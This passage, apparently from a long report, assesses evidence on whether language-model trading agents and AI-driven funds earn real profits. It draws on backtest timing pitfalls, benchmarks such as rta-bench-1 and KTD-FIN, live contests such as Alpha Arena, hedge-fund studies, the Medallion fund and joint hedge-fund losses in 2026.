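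Luck made a large difference to single runs. Changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the returns of the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### The headline that arrived after the close

US companies often publish their results a few minutes after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so the simulated trader reads the announcement and then buys at the closing price set before it came out.

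Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. When news was matched to trades by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade in 2026. When each headline was used only after its publication time and trades were made at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 103.0 basis points a trade by calendar date but lost 8.3 with the correct timing.

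rta-bench-1 uses publication times, and its agents gained nothing measurable from the news. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive headlines, but the benchmark's news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded with no headlines, and then with headlines belonging to other companies. Removing the headlines changed the return by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7, so the news could still have been worth about 3 points in each period. The result rules out only a large benefit.

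Prices had absorbed much of the news by the time the agents could trade. After earnings announcements by ten heavily covered companies in 2026, shares moved 0.92% in the direction of the news by the next day's close, and 0.40 percentage points of that move came within about an hour. A trader who waited until the next open would have earned 0.31% after costs, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of 143 events.

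Checks for leaked future information also need careful timing. Wang replayed the recorded runs on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day was random. Without a leak, what the agent saw before that day would stay the same. In 2026, this check missed three kinds of planted leak because the agent never traded on the chosen days. After Wang switched to days on which the agent did trade, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

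### Memory without profit

The models in rta-bench-1 could recall 2022 but didn't seem to profit from it. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names and dates didn't improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, the version with names and dates earned an average of 1.3 percentage points more than the version without them. In 38 of those pairs, it also had more market exposure, which is a likelier source of the gain than better choices.

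This result seems to conflict with *Profit Mirage*, whose agents did much better in a period covered by their training data. Both findings may be right, because a model that can answer a question about a past price move doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it reads 56 rows of indicators and has to fill in an order form. A different prompt might lead the model to use it, so one test that found no benefit from memory isn't enough reason to trust a backtest on years before the cutoff.

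### Stronger models on Chinese shares

Larger models might do better than those in rta-bench-1. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten of the strongest models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their benchmark, KTD-FIN, covers the large companies in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each day an agent could call six tools that returned prices and indicators, but no news, and then submit orders for the next market open.

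Much of that period lies before the models' training cutoffs, so Zhu and colleagues hid company codes and dates from the agents. To check the masking, they asked ten strong models to identify the companies. The best model included the right company among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and named both the company and the approximate date at most 1.5% of the time.

Real stock codes had a strong effect on the agents' stated reasons. When it could see them, the model Step-3.5-Flash described one company as a leader in liquor and mentioned a particular day's price jump, neither of which was in its data. With the codes hidden, it cited only price rankings. Given only codes and its account balance, it traded if the codes were real and stayed in cash if they were not. But with the tools available, its returns barely changed, with a median of −2.1% with real codes and −1.8% with hidden ones over a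 set of short test windows.

Zhu and colleagues then split each agent's return into the part due to the market, the part due to the agent's preferred investment styles, and the remainder, which they attributed to picking particular shares. The table gives the figures in percent, except for the last column, which shows how many times a year the agent traded the value of its portfolio. Holding the index returned 36.9%.

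| Model | Total return | Market | Styles | Selection | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
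| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

Half of the agents beat the index, but only one had a selection figure above zero, and it was barely positive. The parts don't add up to the total return, mainly because they are sums of daily returns and the total is compounded. The gap for GPT-5.5 is larger than compounding can explain. The total is the median over several runs and the parts are averages, so GPT-5.5's runs probably differed widely.

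The four agents that traded most also had the four worst selection figures. The benchmark's buying and selling costs average 10 basis points per unit of trading, so a turnover of 100 costs about 10% a year. These agents' selection losses were much larger, which means they lost mostly through poor choices rather than trading costs.

The split between styles and selection may understate skill. The style factors come from the same kind of price and volume data that the agents saw, so an agent that correctly judged which styles would do well would get credit only under styles. Hiding company names also removes knowledge that a live agent could fairly use, such as what a company makes.

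Still, ordinary trained models did the same with less risk. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 forecasting models on data up to 2022 and tested them by trading over the same period. The best of the eight they highlight returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, while no language-model agent had a ratio above 1.15. Those trained models tended to pick low-volatility shares with a steady upward trend, while the language models tended to pick volatile shares whose prices had just moved.

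### Live contests

A live test avoids leakage because the models' training data can't include future prices. In the first season of Alpha Arena, six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency contracts from 17 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
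| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Claude's account had been worth $12,296 shortly before its bitcoin trade closed on 20 October, so it lost more than half of its value in two weeks. With leverage this high, the ranking is almost no evidence of skill. If bitcoin moves 2% on a typical day and an account keeps a position of 6.5 times its value, the standard deviation of the account's return over 17 days is about 54%. A model that traded at random could easily gain a fifth or lose half.

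Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that one short season wasn't enough to identify a best model. It was more interested in how the models behaved, and it found persistent differences. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, for example, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. The models were also very sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares, according to a Bloomberg article in ThinkAdvisor (2026). The accounts together lost about a third of their money, and six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each of Qwen's trades was for a tenth of the account and cost 3 basis points of the amount traded, trading costs would have taken 4.3% of the account in two weeks.

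Other contests had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 of them. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With many entrants, luck alone would probably produce a profitable model in each contest, so the median is a better guide to skill.

Live trading also tests things that a simulator can only estimate, such as fees and whether orders fill. But nobody can rerun a past day with another seed or let a newer model trade it, and a live record takes years to become informative. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2 on average, and vendors usually replace a model long before that. If an operator switches to the new model, the longer record combines the results of different policies.

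Publicity distorts the evidence in both directions. Many arenas are run by start-ups that use them to attract customers for other products, which rewards spectacle and high leverage. But Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone whose agent starts to work will keep quiet about it. He also says that no trading bot he follows has yet shown a lasting edge.

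### The case for the agents

Language models extract some information from news. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, lists forecasting price moves from headlines among their strengths, and related research found that they could do this with headlines published after the model's training cutoff, more strongly among small companies. Wang's results are compatible with this. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of headlines, its scores had a small but significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked shares changed every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points for each purchase or sale would have eliminated the profit. News should also reach prices fastest for giant companies like the 56 in rta-bench-1, so its results are weak evidence about smaller ones.

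An agent might also improve with experience. In *EvolveTrade*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite the trading agent's prompt at regular intervals, based on its recent trades and results. They tested it on the shares of 15 large US companies in separate months after the model's cutoff. With GPT-5-mini, the self-revising agent returned 5.1% in January 2025, −6.6% in April and 6.8% in September. Its compounded return over the three months was 4.9%, compared with 3.2% for an agent with the same tools and a fixed prompt, and 7.4% for holding the 15 shares. The revisions helped in the two rising months and hurt in April, when the market fell sharply and recovered. A one-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, so the agent's September ratio of 8.4 is hard to distinguish from the 8.35 for holding the shares.

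The strongest evidence in the agents' favour is that they can follow instructions. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. In all six paired runs the agent held less in shares, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. None of the rules Wang tried improved the agent's choice of shares. The cash rule needed little judgement, because the benchmark's program had already labelled the market as calm or dangerous, and a few lines of code could have applied the rule. Following instructions would be more useful when they are hard to put into code, such as avoiding companies with a serious legal dispute, but these tests didn't measure that.

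Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, thinks that models are good at research and at choosing tools, but that they need a lot of supporting software to have a chance of making money. This suggests using them to write strategies. Li and colleagues built such a system after finding that their five trading agents relied on memory. The model writes a trading rule as code, a search procedure tries variations, and a simulator tests them on altered versions of the market. They report out-of-sample Sharpe ratios 1.4 times those of the best rival.

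The language models in Everesteer's contest and Gencay's test also worked this way, with mixed results on later data. The results of a language-model search need the same correction for the number of attempts as those of any other search. Training data can also bias the results, because a model may propose rules that the data described as profitable.

Written strategies are easier to check, however. AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading* gives a model the exact rules of a strategy, asks it to program a backtest, and compares its output with a verified program's, so mistakes show up immediately. A rule written as code makes the same trades every time and doesn't change when a vendor updates the model. Anyone can rerun it on data from after it was written, which isn't possible with a live agent.

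## What do funds that trade real money show?

Hedge funds that trade on learned models have not clearly beaten other hedge funds since 2017. At least one firm has profited from statistical models for more than thirty years, but its staff keep changing those models. Funds pay real fees and trading costs, and some have traded for decades, whereas the accounts in Alpha Arena traded for two weeks. But funds are secretive, and their results are weaker evidence because outsiders seldom know what a fund's model does or when a person overruled it.

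### Mutual funds and AIEQ

Mutual funds are the easiest funds to study because they have to publish their results. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren compared 15 US mutual funds that used machine learning to pick shares with 611 funds whose managers picked them, from November 2017 to December 2019. According to Swedroe (2022), in *Man versus machine*, the AI funds' performance did not differ significantly from the market's in 25 of the 26 months, and they had no significant alpha.

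Over only twenty-six months, a fund whose return typically differs from the market's by 5% a year would have to beat the market by nearly 7% a year to be two standard errors ahead. So the study rules out a large edge but not a useful one of 1% or 2% a year.

The AI funds beat the human-run funds. Swedroe attributes this mainly to lower turnover, 31% a year against 72%, and to slightly better stock-picking. The saving from lower turnover must have been small, though. If replacing a holding costs 0.5% of its value, cutting turnover by 41 percentage points saves about 0.2% of the portfolio a year.

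AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund that opened in October 2017, was the first public fund of this kind. It used IBM's Watson system to help choose US shares. It raised more than $70 million within weeks but had only about $120 million in August 2022. AIEQ fell much further than the S&P 500 in 2022, and its return from launch to the end of 2025 was far below the index's. One fund's record can't settle much, but AIEQ's covers eight years, four times as long as the mutual-fund study.

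Trading costs also limit funds that trade real money. Southern Methodist University's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) describes the university's research, in which simply following machine-learning signals led to high turnover and prohibitive trading costs. The most successful funds combined the models with human judgement, and the benefits were stronger at smaller funds. The difference by size fits the idea that competition and fund size erode the profit from a pattern, since a small fund can trade a weak signal without moving prices much.

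### AI-driven hedge funds

Hedge funds, which take money from institutions and wealthy investors, face fewer limits on borrowing and short selling. The main study of their use of AI, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), examined 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. It counted a fund as AI-driven only if the fund's strategy description mentioned applying AI techniques to prediction and trading signals.

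Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month, or roughly 6% a year, according to the NBER summary *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). In later years the lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 6 basis points each year. At that rate, a 50-basis-point lead would disappear in a little over eight years. Hedge funds normally report returns after fees, so investors probably received most of the early lead.

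AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same firm by about 35 basis points a month, which makes it less likely that they did better only because better firms ran them. But a firm may assign its best people to its new AI fund, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

Competition, a change in the markets these funds trade, or early luck could explain the decline. Chen and colleagues found that the lead also shrank among funds that had adopted AI early, which counts against the explanation that later, weaker imitators dragged down the average. Luck is harder to rule out because AI-driven funds were rare in the early years, holding roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of US hedge-fund assets from 2014 to 2020, compared with about 1.2% to 1.4% from 2022 to 2024. The funds also mostly trade futures and other liquid instruments in diversified macro strategies, so a few good years for trend-following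 could have lifted many of them together.

The study found no sign that firms attracted investors' money by disclosing their use of AI unless their returns were also good.

### Was it the model or a person?

The hedge-fund study relies on what funds say about themselves. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, tested how reliable such labels are. They classified 1,067 brochures that US investment advisers had filed with the regulator by whether the adviser said it used AI or machine learning in its research or decisions. Then they had a second language model apply the same rule to the same passages.

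The two classifiers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.342, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Meng and Chen had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.60 as a failure. The classifiers agreed on fewer than half of the advisers that at least one labelled as AI users.

Part of the problem is vague wording. A brochure may say that analysts "may use" machine-learning tools, which covers both a network that places every order and a chatbot that summarises reports. Another part is that people and models often share a decision. One person chooses the data, a model ranks the shares, a second person sets the position limits, and a third switches the model off in a crisis. Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021), a blog post on Chen and Ren's study, also questioned whether "AI-powered" was well defined.

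Mislabelling usually shrinks the measured gap between AI funds and other funds, because each group then includes some funds that belong in the other. So a small gap is weaker evidence against learned policies than it looks.

### Funds that drop out of the record

Hedge funds don't have to report to the commercial databases that researchers use, and funds that fail stop reporting. Suppose 100 funds earn an average of 5%, and ten of them close after losing 15% each. The other 90 average 7.2%. Canoe, which sells data on private funds, acknowledges in its 2025 report on hedge funds that this bias probably makes its index look better than the industry.

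Backfilling adds to the bias. A fund may trade privately for two years and join a database only if those years went well, and the database may then add the earlier returns to the fund's history. This matters most for a new type of fund, because start-up years make up a large share of its record. Backfilling could have inflated the early lead of AI-driven funds, and it is a particular problem for indices of AI hedge funds. The best-known index, from the data firm Eurekahedge, averages a small number of funds that chose to report.

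Secrecy can also bias the record downwards. A fund with a strong edge and all the money it can use has no reason to advertise, so the databases can miss the best results as well as the worst.

### The Medallion fund

The strongest evidence that statistical trading can stay profitable comes from Medallion, a fund closed to outside investors. It began trading in 1988 and is run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Its only losing year after fees was 1989.

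Luck can't account for Medallion's returns. Its yearly returns before fees averaged about twice their standard deviation, which gives a t-statistic of about 11 over 31 years. The best of 10,000 worthless strategies would, on average, have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 over the same period.

Outsiders know the methods only in outline. An early partner, Leonard Baum, helped develop the mathematics of hidden Markov models, the family that includes Hamilton's model of recessions. In the 1990s Renaissance hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM. Medallion makes a very large number of small bets, typically held for days or less, and borrows heavily to enlarge them.

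Zuckerman reports Mercer's remark that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If each bet wins or loses the same amount, that edge is worth 1.5% of the amount at stake. For N independent bets a year,

SR ≈ 0.015·√N.

With one bet every trading day, the Sharpe ratio would be 0.24, and it would take about 70 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With 18,000 bets a year, or about 70 a day, the ratio would be 2. Real bets overlap, so Medallion would need more bets than that. A fund that bets often can also detect sooner that a signal has faded, as with execution policies.

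Renaissance also keeps the fund small, at around $10 billion, by paying out profits. If it reinvested them, a $10 billion fund earning 39% a year would grow to about $270 billion in ten years, far more than it could trade on short-lived price patterns. The firm closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993 and later bought out the remaining ones.

Medallion is therefore poor evidence that a trained policy can be left to trade without human intervention. Its researchers keep looking for new signals and dropping those that fade. During the forced selling of August 2007, Simons cut positions against the advice of colleagues who wanted to trust the model. The fund's record shows that a skilled team can replace fading patterns faster than they disappear, but it is little help in estimating how long any single model lasted.

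### The funds Renaissance sells to others

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which are larger than Medallion and hold shares for much longer. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the outside funds lost about a fifth to a third of their value. Both traded through the pandemic with much the same tools.

Renaissance told its investors that the outside funds had too little protection when shares collapsed in March, then too much during the rebound because the models had overcorrected. It added that models trained on historical data could be expected to behave abnormally in an abnormal year. The overcorrection resembles the lag in volatility targeting.

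Holding periods are the most likely reason for the gap. A policy that trades every day or two gets new data throughout a crisis, and it can profit from temporary price moves caused by other people's forced sales. One that holds shares for months gets only a few independent observations from the same crisis. This is an inference, since nobody outside the firm has seen either model.

Systematic share funds lost money in a different way in June and July 2025. They lost a little on most days as speculative shares that many of them had sold short kept rising. There was no crash, so a limit on daily losses would hardly have helped, and a series of small losses looks at first like ordinary noise.

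### The days when every kind of fund lost

In 2026, different kinds of hedge fund began to lose money on the same days. Goldman Sachs tracks three groups through its prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. Stock pickers choose shares by judgement, systematic funds trade by algorithm, and multi-strategy funds combine many teams. According to Goldman figures reported in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026), the three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day from the pandemic to the end of 2025, but they did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026.

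A fourth day followed on 22 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. The table gives each group's return in percent.

| Day in 2026 | Stock pickers | Systematic | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | −0.84 | −0.76 | −1.9 |
| 28 July | below −0.8 | below −0.8 | below −0.8 |
| 15 October | −0.9 | about −1 | about −1 |
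| 22 October | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

The February figures come from Mackenzie's Reuters report the next day. The systematic loss is just short of the threshold, so Goldman presumably revised it later.

Goldman described 4 February as a momentum sell-off, when shares that had been rising fell sharply. July was worse for many funds. Asia-focused stock pickers were heading for their largest monthly loss on record as crowded bets on AI companies unwound (Zhen, 2026, *Asia stock-picking hedge funds set for record monthly loss, Goldman says*). Goldman said funds cut their positions that month in one of the sharpest such episodes of the decade, according to International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed* (2026).

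Stock pickers then lost 3.5% in October, and systematic funds lost 3.6%. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3% (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*).

Despite those losses, systematic funds were up 10.8% for the year in early July, after losing a quarter of their gains in about two weeks (Mackenzie and Cooper, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*). By late October, after their worst week since 2024, they were still up 18.7% (Reuters, *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell*, 2026).

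### How much of this is crowding?

Bruno Schneller, whose firm Erlen Capital Management invests in hedge funds, thinks the October losses showed how much of the industry was trading one theme through portfolios that looked different. A learned policy can join such a trade without any view on AI. If shares in chipmakers have risen for a year, a network trained on past prices may buy them for their momentum and end up holding the same shares as a stock picker who bought them for their earnings. When either has to sell, the selling pushes the price down and both lose money.

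The best evidence for this comes from equity market-neutral funds, whose returns should not depend on the market's direction. They lost 2.48% in October 2026, their worst October on record, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.87% (Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*). Even a fund with a fifth of the market's exposure would have lost less than 0.2% from that fall.

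Other evidence fits less well. Goldman traced the systematic funds' losses around the start of July to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market, while the stock pickers lost on crowded technology shares they owned. Violent price swings can hurt both sides of a trade, so the two groups can lose money at the same time without having similar holdings.

Counting days below a fixed threshold also fails to separate overlap from volatility. If a group's daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.3%, a loss of more than 0.8% happens about once a year under a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.5%, it happens about once every 18 trading days. Funds that borrowed more, or traded in a more volatile year, would have more joint losses even if their positions overlapped no more than before.

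Chen and colleagues found little crowding among AI-driven funds. The returns of two such funds had an average correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two other funds in the same strategy category. This result is fragile, because the August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* had reported that AI funds moved together more than others did. The data also end in 2024 and cover funds that mostly trade futures, whereas the 2026 losses were in shares.

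Meng and Chen studied selling under stress among mutual funds and similar public funds. In March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, funds whose advisers disclosed AI use overlapped more in the shares they sold than the comparison funds did, but all three differences were small enough to be chance. In ordinary months, these funds' returns were no more alike than those of other funds. Low correlation in ordinary months is only limited evidence of safety, because the market-neutral funds of August 2007 also looked safe until several of them had to sell in the same week.
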